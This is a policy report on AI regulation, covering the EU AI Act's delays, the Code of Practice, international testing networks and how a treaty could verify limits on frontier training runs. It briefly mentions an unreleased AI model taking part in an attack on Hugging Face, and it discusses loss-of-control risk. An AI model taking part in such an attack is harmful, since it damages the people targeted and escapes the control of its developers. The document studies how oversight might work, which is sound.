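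The outside assessor, called a notified body, is usually a private testing organisation that a member state has designated. The company normally chooses and pays its notified body, so the arrangement has some of the same weaknesses as the American proposals for licensed verifiers.

The Omnibus makes one narrow exception to this arrangement. When a developer builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for that assessment and gives the work to a notified body. The developer pays, but the assessor acts for the Commission, which can dismiss it immediately for poor work. This is similar to the use of assigned auditors in the Gujarat experiment, although the exception will probably apply mostly to a few biometric products.

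Late standards affect these groups differently. A hiring company may assess itself whether or not any standards exist. A manufacturer covered by a product law that allows self-assessment can use that option only if it has also applied standards or Commission specifications that cover all of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. Until such standards or specifications exist, it has to pay a notified body.

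### Why the deadlines moved

The duties for hiring software and other listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The official reasons were that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had already asked for a two-year pause because they found the rules unclear and overlapping. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical experts.

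CEN and CENELEC responded by shortening their procedure. If national members support a draft at the comment stage, the bodies can now publish it without a final vote and leave the comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "exceptional and temporary". The shorter procedure saves time, but serious criticism of a draft may not change the version companies use first.

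The new dates still leave little time. In May 2026 the standard on logging was only at the comment stage, with publication planned for 30 May 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. EN 18286 appeared in the Official Journal about three months after it was adopted. If the logging standard takes as long, companies will have roughly three months to apply it before their duties begin.

Critics see the Omnibus as deregulation. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* calls it the first significant rollback of EU digital rules, and reports that it exempted machinery from most of the AI Act after lobbying by the German chancellor. A wiki is weak evidence for a claim about political influence, and the official reason for the exemption was overlap with existing machinery law. That law must include equivalent safety requirements for AI by August 2028.

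Some delay was reasonable, because a small company can't easily work out from the Act alone what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is. But the Commission had the fallback of writing the missing specifications itself, and the Omnibus acknowledges that those were late too.

The treatment of existing products may matter more than the 16-month delay. A system on the market before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the Omnibus extends this exemption to later copies of the same model. A company could therefore release hiring software in November 2027 and sell that version for years without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those sold to private employers have no such deadline. Most software needs frequent updates, which should limit the problem, though companies will have a reason to argue that each update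 is minor.

### Who decides what is fair

The most serious objection to relying on standards is that it lets private organisations decide questions about fundamental rights. In the earlier example, a hiring tool advances women at 0.8 times the rate of men. The Act requires companies to look for discrimination and reduce it, but it doesn't set a minimum ratio. The tool would pass a standard that accepted 0.8 and fail one that required 0.9. If the standard left the ratio to each company, the tool's seller would decide. Engineers can explain how to measure the ratio, but they have no special authority to decide how much inequality is acceptable.

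Industry experts do much of the drafting. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has looked into whether the process is transparent and inclusive enough. Access to the finished standards is also a problem because standards bodies normally sell them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest can require free access to them.

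Defenders can reply that the Commission decides what the standards must cover and can refuse to cite a bad one. Authorities can also rebut the presumption in a particular case. ANEC, a European consumer group, also worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

These replies are fairly convincing for technical matters such as the format of a log. They are much less convincing for the hiring ratio, because an authority that thinks 0.8 is too low would have to challenge a standard the Commission had already accepted. It would be better for elected legislators, or at least the Commission, to set such limits and leave the standards bodies to specify how to measure compliance.

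### The separate track for general-purpose models

A frontier model has no single use, so the EU can't classify it by use, as it does hiring software. All developers of general-purpose models must instead keep technical documents, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

The Act presumes that models above its threshold of 10^25 operations pose "systemic risk" (risk of large-scale harm), and it gives their developers further duties. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will, and may argue that the model is an exception.

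A developer of such a model must also evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. The developer must report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers it runs on. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission has in mind, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Publishing the model's weights doesn't exempt a developer from these duties.

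The Act doesn't require an annual audit like the one in Illinois. It also doesn't cover models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. It may therefore not have covered the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face attack.

### The Code of Practice

No harmonised standard for general-purpose models was ready when their developers' duties began in August 2025, so the EU used a faster instrument, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote it in under a year, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

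The safety chapter requires signatories to adopt a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, with two exceptions. A signatory may skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. It may also skip them if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

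The second exception is understandable while there are so few qualified evaluators, but a developer could exploit it by offering poor terms, receiving no suitable applications and proceeding alone. The AI Office would have to check whether the developer had seriously searched for evaluators.

The Code's rules on reporting incidents are stricter than the American state laws in at least one respect. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days of learning of it, even if nobody is hurt.

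OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In summer 2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Signing the Code is voluntary and carries less legal weight than following a harmonised standard. The Omnibus states that the EU's codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A signatory can cite its compliance with the Code as evidence that it meets the Act's requirements, and the Commission can take its commitments into account when setting a fine. A developer that doesn't sign, such as Meta in 2025, has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them. The main benefit of signing is therefore knowing in advance what the AI Office expects, which is very useful when the law is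 vague.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, order corrections and have a model restricted or withdrawn. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million.

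A developer with $30 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $900 million, 300 times New York's highest fine for a single violation. In the earlier example, such a developer gained $14.4 million by skipping a week of tests. The maximum European fine would deter it if the chance of punishment were above 1.6 percent:

$14.4 million ÷ $900 million = 0.016

The Commission may well impose fines much smaller than the maximum. Edwin Weijdema of Veeam, a data management company, expects orders to fix problems to outnumber large fines in the first year. He also thinks that having to stop using a system could hurt companies more than a fine (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). If the same developer made a fifth of its sales in Europe, withdrawing all its models there would cost it about $16 million in revenue a day, and its losses would pass $900 million after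 55 days.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and reportedly went to some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents developers in these dealings and 29 August was a Saturday.

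The Commission was still reviewing replies in October, including some from Chinese companies, and it hadn't named the recipients of its requests. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. No fine or order to withdraw a model appears to have followed by early December. If the replies are inadequate, the Commission could next evaluate a model itself, with help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

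Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, thinks the AI Office should use its powers more actively. He complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post". The Code allows five days for reporting a serious breach, so the post may have appeared before any report was due. But the office does depend heavily on what developers tell it, which is a weakness.

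The AI Office has opened new channels for outside information. Employees and contractors can report problems anonymously, and companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain about its developer. But the complaints tool for the general public doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. A company attacked by an AI agent therefore can't use these channels to complain that the developer failed to test or secure the model, unless the company also builds on that model.

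## Shared standards and mutual recognition between countries

The EU's AI Act already applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, including American and Chinese developers. Rules can also spread between countries without a treaty, because trade law favours international standards, testing institutes can align their methods, and countries can accept each other's certificates.

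### When companies follow the strictest market

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" to describe how companies apply EU rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making several. When the EU required a common charging port for phones, for example, Apple adopted it on iPhones sold worldwide.

Companies don't always apply one jurisdiction's rules worldwide. Before Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers everywhere, while Facebook moved about 1.5 billion non-European users from its Irish terms of service to its American ones. Facebook had more to lose from applying the law worldwide and could easily separate its users by location.

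Whether one country's rules for frontier models benefit users elsewhere depends on what the rules require. A developer trains a model once and can run most of its safety tests once, so outside testing for the EU also benefits users in Brazil. But developers can easily vary filters and labels by country. They can also delay or withhold a model in a strict market. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU, citing uncertainty about the rules.

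By acting together, small countries can reduce the risk that a company leaves. Suppose a safety rule would cost a developer $500 million a year. A country where it earns $150 million in profit can't impose the rule alone, because the developer would do better to leave. If five such countries had the same rule, leaving them all would cost the developer $750 million in profit, so it would stay. Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, has suggested that mid-sized countries and California combine their economic influence in this way, Jefferson Public Radio reports. In August 2026, California aligned the timing of its watermarking rules for AI-generated content with Europe's.

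Market pressure works poorly on models that a developer uses only internally, because countries aren't buying those models and so can't threaten to stop.

### What trade law adds

Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. If a country's regulation has such an aim and follows an international standard, other members must presume that it isn't an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

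Peru used this agreement against the EU in 2002. European law allowed only one species of fish to be sold as "sardines", while an international food standard allowed others under qualified names such as "Pacific sardines". Peru won, and the EU had to change its rule.

Besides strengthening weak AI laws, the same agreement could put pressure on countries to weaken strict ones. If a country required tests for biological danger, a trading partner might argue that meeting ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management, was enough. The country would have a good answer, because that standard requires no such tests. But a weak international standard that did mention them would be harder to dismiss.

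In practice this pressure is modest. The agreement covers goods, and governments usually treat access to a model over the internet as a service. WTO rules on standards are looser for services. Countries can also invoke national security. And since the end of 2019 the WTO's appeal body has had too few members to hear cases, so a government that loses can often block the ruling by appealing.

Trade law gives governments a reason to compete over who writes the international standard, and whoever supplies the first draft usually has a good deal of influence over the final text. A consortium run by America's National Institute of Standards and Technology is preparing "zero drafts" of standards for testing AI, which it will submit to standards bodies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*.

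### The network of testing institutes

A shared standard is of little use if two countries apply the same test and get different results. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their new AI safety institutes. They would share information about models' capabilities and risks and monitor incidents, according to a UK government press release.

The network began work that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, as listed in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

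The members have run three joint testing exercises:

- In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. Seemingly minor differences in method, and in how testers hosted the model, could affect the results.
- In early 2025, nine members tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, from French to Telugu. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language. So did the reliability of the AI "judge" that marked the answers, when the testers compared it with human markers.
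- In July 2025, the same nine tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. They concentrated on problems of method because tests of agents were still so new.

The United States did not take part in the second or third exercise.

These were fairly easy cases, since the institutes cooperated closely and relied heavily on open models and public tests. Tests of dangerous abilities are likely to vary more. Two institutes that gave GPT-6 Astra different time limits in Zero Energy, the simulated company network, could report opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Before countries rely on each other's results, they have to agree on time limits, tools, computing budgets and scoring.

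In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", a word the US government had dropped from its own institute's name in June. The US government had also given that institute the job of protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. The US probably finds it easier to stay in a network devoted to measurement than in one that appears to be preparing common rules.

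The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They also discussed unsolved problems in testing agents. A common guide makes results easier to compare, but the network doesn't certify models or require members to act on each other's findings.

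### Accepting a foreign certificate

Under a mutual recognition agreement, one country accepts another's tests or certificates in place of its own. In the more cautious form, a foreign laboratory checks a product against the importing country's rules, while in the more ambitious form, the importing country accepts the foreign rules as good enough.

Even a cautious form of mutual recognition can take decades. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed in principle to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. The American drug regulator did not finish assessing the inspectorates of all EU member states until July 2019, even though both sides had long experience of inspecting factories. There are still almost no certificates for frontier AI models that countries could recognise.

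Separate agreements between pairs of countries also multiply quickly. Linking every pair among *n* countries takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, so the network's ten members would need 45.

Mutual recognition can also reward leniency. Suppose ten regulators each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that applies to all ten has a 65 percent chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the other countries would then have to admit the model. The countries could prevent developers from applying to several regulators by assigning each developer to one and sharing every rejection. They would still need a way to tell whether a regulator had become careless.

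### Certifying regulators

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a way to do that in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify countries' systems of regulation and leave individual companies and models to national regulators. The scheme would work in four steps:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. An International AI Organization checks whether each country has adopted those standards and enforces them.
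3. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries.
4. Members may also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to those countries. The organisation could make both trade restrictions a condition of certification.

The international body would not need to see any company's model weights, which makes the scheme easier for governments to accept. A single certification would also replace the 45 separate agreements.

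The trade restrictions give countries a reason to join. Suppose a country exports $10 billion worth of AI products a year and saves $1 billion by regulating them lightly. If it stays out, it loses its sales to members, so joining becomes worthwhile once members buy more than a tenth of its exports. Each new member adds to the pressure on countries still outside.

Import bans also hurt the countries that impose them. If the United States didn't qualify, members would have to refuse products made with American AI, including much of the world's software, and few governments would do that. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether a car's designers had used a model from an uncertified country. Controls on chips look more practical because few companies make the most advanced ones, though the countries where those companies operate would have to agree.

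### Aviation's audits of regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited national aviation regulators since 1999. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines and investigating accidents. They give the country a score and publish a warning if they find a "significant safety concern".

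The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can't ground an airline, but a bad audit has consequences because other governments can restrict the audited country's airlines, which need their permission to land. In 2015, ICAO flagged Thailand over the way its regulator had licensed airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and the United States, which does its own ratings of foreign regulators, downgraded Thailand that December. Thailand reorganised its regulator and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. The United States didn't restore Thailand's top rating until 2025.

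The audits are better at finding missing laws and inspectors than at finding a capable regulator that has grown too close to its industry. The United States scored far above the world average in the years when its regulator was delegating most of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing. An AI version could easily have the same weakness, since the countries with the most expert regulators will often be those with the largest developers. Its auditors should therefore repeat a sample of each regulator's assessments as well as examine the regulator's procedures.

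### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows that such a system can work without a treaty. The G7, a group of wealthy democracies, founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It publishes 40 recommendations, and teams from other countries evaluate how well each government follows them. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan. The worst cases go on a "black list", and the FATF asks its members to take measures against them. Myanmar joined Iran and North Korea on the black list in 2022.

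Banks treat countries on the FATF's lists as risky, so being listed is expensive. Kida and Paetzold, in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Governments have responded by changing their laws. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012.

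Adopting the recommendations has done less to stop money laundering. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 percent of laundered money, probably about 0.2 percent. That figure predates many of the reforms, but the FATF still finds that countries are much better at passing laws than at getting results from them. Some governments have also used the rules as a pretext for restricting charities.

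The lists are also harder on weaker countries. In 2016 evaluators found the United States non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership, yet the FATF has never grey-listed it. An AI body would face a worse version of this problem, because the country with the most important developers would probably also be the hardest to penalise.

### The declarations of 2026

Governments are still far from creating any such body, though some began to ask for one in 2026. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement at the United Nations, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders backed it at the launch, representing the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway,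 Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By October, nearly 30 countries supported it, according to Finland's foreign ministry.

The statement calls on companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators. It calls on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. But companies can't make testing mandatory for their rivals, and the statement doesn't commit its signatories to pass laws requiring it.

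The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories of the statement, which sets no thresholds and creates no agency (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objects that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He is right that governments shouldn't wait, but they can negotiate better laws while enforcing the ones they have.

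France launched the Paris Call on 9 November. Its first signatories were six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish "non-sensitive findings" in a standard format in a public repository, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration refers to safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", which would allow a country to accept foreign ones. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers also agreed to build ways to interrupt their models.

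The Paris Call is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, does not object to its contents but expects it to fail unless regulators follow it up, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. The public repository would still be useful, because regulators could compare models without negotiating separately with each developer.

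### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, and neither sets standards. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments can discuss, among other things, how to make their rules compatible. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

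In September the panel released a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control, on the same day as the Finnish and Norwegian statement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed both and urged outside experts to work with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel's work overlaps with the International AI Safety Report (2026), a separate review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Such reviews can help governments agree on which dangers a standard should cover, but other people still have to write the tests for those dangers.

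### Secret results and small institutes

The Paris Call promises to publish only non-sensitive findings, but the most important findings are often sensitive. If a British test shows that a model can help someone make a pathogen, a regulator in Singapore needs to know how, but tests of this kind have to stay secret.

Institutes could build trust without revealing their test questions by checking one another as medical laboratories do, by analysing identical samples. Each institute would run its own secret test on the same five models and rank them from least to most dangerous. There are 120 possible orders, so two institutes that ranked at random would produce the same order less than 1 percent of the time. Institutes whose rankings matched would have some reason to trust each other's verdicts on a sixth model, though they would still need to agree on a pass mark.

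Many countries couldn't take part on equal terms. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years. One year's share, roughly US$7 million, would pay for about seven moderate-assurance audits at the estimated minimum of $1 million each, with nothing left for research. Kenya is the network's only African member. Countries without an institute would have to accept certificates they couldn't check, so recognition wouldn't be mutual. Pooling budgets for regional institutes seems better than asking every government to build its own.

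### Absent powers and rival blocs

The United States and China, which have the leading developers, had not signed the Paris Call when it was announced. Google and Meta had not signed either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. China also isn't in the network of institutes. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to 2, and the United States cast one of the two votes against.

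Both countries signed a declaration at a summit in New Delhi that month, but a White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI at the same event (The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*). The declaration proposed a "voluntary and non-binding" collection of shared tools and tests (Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*, 2026). Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks an international framework for evaluation will be very hard to create until the United States has a domestic one. He is probably right about mandatory tests, but less so about shared methods, which the institutes are already developing.

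China and the United States are also building separate groups. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI supply chains, and has signed a declaration with nine partners, according to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration*. Neither group has a common safety test for frontier models. If each adopted its own, developers might have to prove the same thing twice or meet conflicting requirements.

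For now, the blocs overlap, since Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the American declaration and the Finnish and Norwegian statement. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to advance international standards, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). If the blocs divide more sharply anyway, countries between them may accept certificates from both sides to keep their access to models. A developer could then enter those markets by passing whichever test was easier.

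## Enforceable treaties and how compliance would be checked

Governments that accept each other's certificates can usually stop doing so at any time. An enforceable treaty needs a definite obligation, a way to detect a breach, and a consequence serious enough to matter to the state responsible. A promise to "promote safe AI" is too vague for any government to clearly break. A ban on training runs above 10^26 operations is definite, but it achieves little if a state can train in secret or faces no consequences when caught.

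### The Council of Europe's convention

One AI treaty already exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. By late October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed the treaty, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database. The signatories include the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, the step that makes it binding.

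The Convention takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. It therefore could not be in force before February 2027, even if four more signatories had ratified it the next day. A Council of Europe leaflet nevertheless describes "a global framework in place".

The Convention's obligations are also loose. States must ensure that AI activities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply the Convention's principles to public bodies, but for private companies they may take "other appropriate measures" instead. Norway promised to apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine chose the alternative. The EU will rely on its AI Act, which companies there already have to follow. The Convention excludes defence and lets states exempt national security work. It also mostly leaves out research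 on systems not yet available for use, so it would probably not cover a developer's unreleased model.

The Convention has no inspectors. Governments report on their own progress to a conference of the parties, and states that disagree are expected to negotiate. The Convention was not designed to stop a dangerous training run and could not do so, but it may help someone whom a public authority's software has treated unfairly, which is closer to its purpose.

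### Nuclear, biological and ozone treaties

| | Obligation | Detection | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | States without nuclear weapons must not acquire them | International inspectors measure nuclear material | Referral to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Never develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons | No inspections | Complaint to the Security Council |
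| Montreal Protocol | Phase out listed chemicals on a fixed schedule | Yearly national reports; scientists also sample the air | Loss of trade in the chemicals |

Nuclear safeguards are a form of accounting. A state declares its uranium and plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measures the material, seals containers and installs cameras. Its inspectors try to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, before a state could make a weapon from it. Advanced AI chips suit this method fairly well, because they are expensive and few factories can make them. But the number of chips needed for a given level of AI ability falls every year, whereas 8 kilograms of plutonium is still a sensible limit after half a century. A state can also copy a finished model quickly, so seizing the chips afterwards would not undo the breach.

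Iraq evaded this accounting by making incomplete declarations. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme that their routine visits had missed, and many states have since accepted wider inspections. North Korea instead announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned much of what they knew from a scientist who defected in 1989. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that the American drug industry lobbied against an inspection protocol in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. The US government rejected the draft protocol in 2001. Like biological research, research on AI algorithms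 is hard to police because a small team in an ordinary building can do important work. Large training runs are easier to police because they need so much equipment.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer. Its members stopped trading the listed chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Every UN member eventually joined. When emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, rose unexpectedly after 2012, scientists noticed the increase in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions later fell.

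AI chips could provide similar trade leverage, as in the proposal to certify national regulators. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for the products they gave up, while a government seeking a military advantage has no obvious substitute for a frontier model. A secret training run also releases nothing into the air that a foreign laboratory could detect.

### Counting chips

New chips are the easiest to count. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that inspectors could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

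Recent experience with export controls is less encouraging. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to seven firms, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. A treaty's inspectors would have better access than export officials do, but smugglers would still have a strong incentive to divert chips.

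Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research institute, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could account for all but about a million. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't necessarily reveal where it is. In a separate effort limited to large sites, Epoch identified facilities that held only 15 percent of the chips.

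### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must check that nobody uses them for a forbidden training run. They can compare serial numbers with a register and install cameras to see whether anyone moves the equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests comparing a building with its plans, as the IAEA does, which could expose a hidden room of chips.

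Power readings can help reveal whether a data centre is training an AI model. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate together and exchange results, so their power use follows a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports a method that recognises this rhythm even when an operator hides training among other declared work. The method caught most concealed runs within a day. The best evasion technique still escaped detection after a day about one time in seven, but it required 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model.

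Inspectors could also monitor a cluster's connection to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of everything that crosses this connection, without requiring two rival states to trust the same processor. Inspectors can use the fingerprints to check an operator's account, but not to find undeclared clusters.

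Training records allow a more direct check. The operator saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and keeps the data used in between. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training and see whether they get nearly the same result. If the operator had falsified 5 percent of 10,000 intervals, repeating 60 of them would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record:

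1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The check would use only 0.6 percent as much computing as the original run. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were running, because an operator could keep perfect records of one run and not declare another.

Future chips might help verify compliance by reporting their location or workload, or by shutting down unless an authority renews a digital licence. But existing chips mostly lack these features, and their owners could refuse to install new software. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude that many of the ideal tools are not yet feasible, but that physical access can often replace them. A treaty signed soon would therefore rely heavily on inspectors inside data centres.

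### A secret run of 10^26 operations

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 10^26 operations or more, and a state tries to complete one in 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds. Each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice. The state would need about 29,000 chips:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000

The chips would cost about $900 million at 2025 prices. They would draw about 29 megawatts, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s.

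If a state built an ordinary data centre, satellites would probably find it. They can reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, largely by their cooling equipment. A facility for 10,000 chips can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few commercial buildings of that size have cooling towers. The electricity company would also see a large load that barely changed between day and night. Aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, so power use alone would not prove that the building held AI chips, but inspectors could use it to decide where to look.

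A state that deliberately hid the facility would be much more likely to avoid detection. For example, it could put the chips beside a smelter so that the heat and electricity use looked normal. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Counting chips would not show whether such a facility existed, since 29,000 is only about 3 percent of the million chips that might remain unaccounted for.

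Using several methods helps if they fail for different reasons. If satellites, power records and informants each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a hidden site, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87.5 percent. In practice, a state might defeat both satellites and aircraft by building underground.

The state could instead run the training inside a declared data centre, where a power meter might detect it. With the best known evasion technique, the state would need about 56,000 chips to finish in the same 100 days, and the meter would collect evidence throughout.

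### Better algorithms and scattered computing

On past trends, better training methods reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. The next table applies that rate to the example, with the chips and the 100 days unchanged.

| Years from now | Chips for the same ability | Power | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29 MW | A large data centre with distinctive cooling |
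| 1 | 9,600 | 10 MW | A site near the limit of reliable satellite detection |
| 3 | 1,100 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 5 | 120 | 0.1 MW | Something close to a shipping container |

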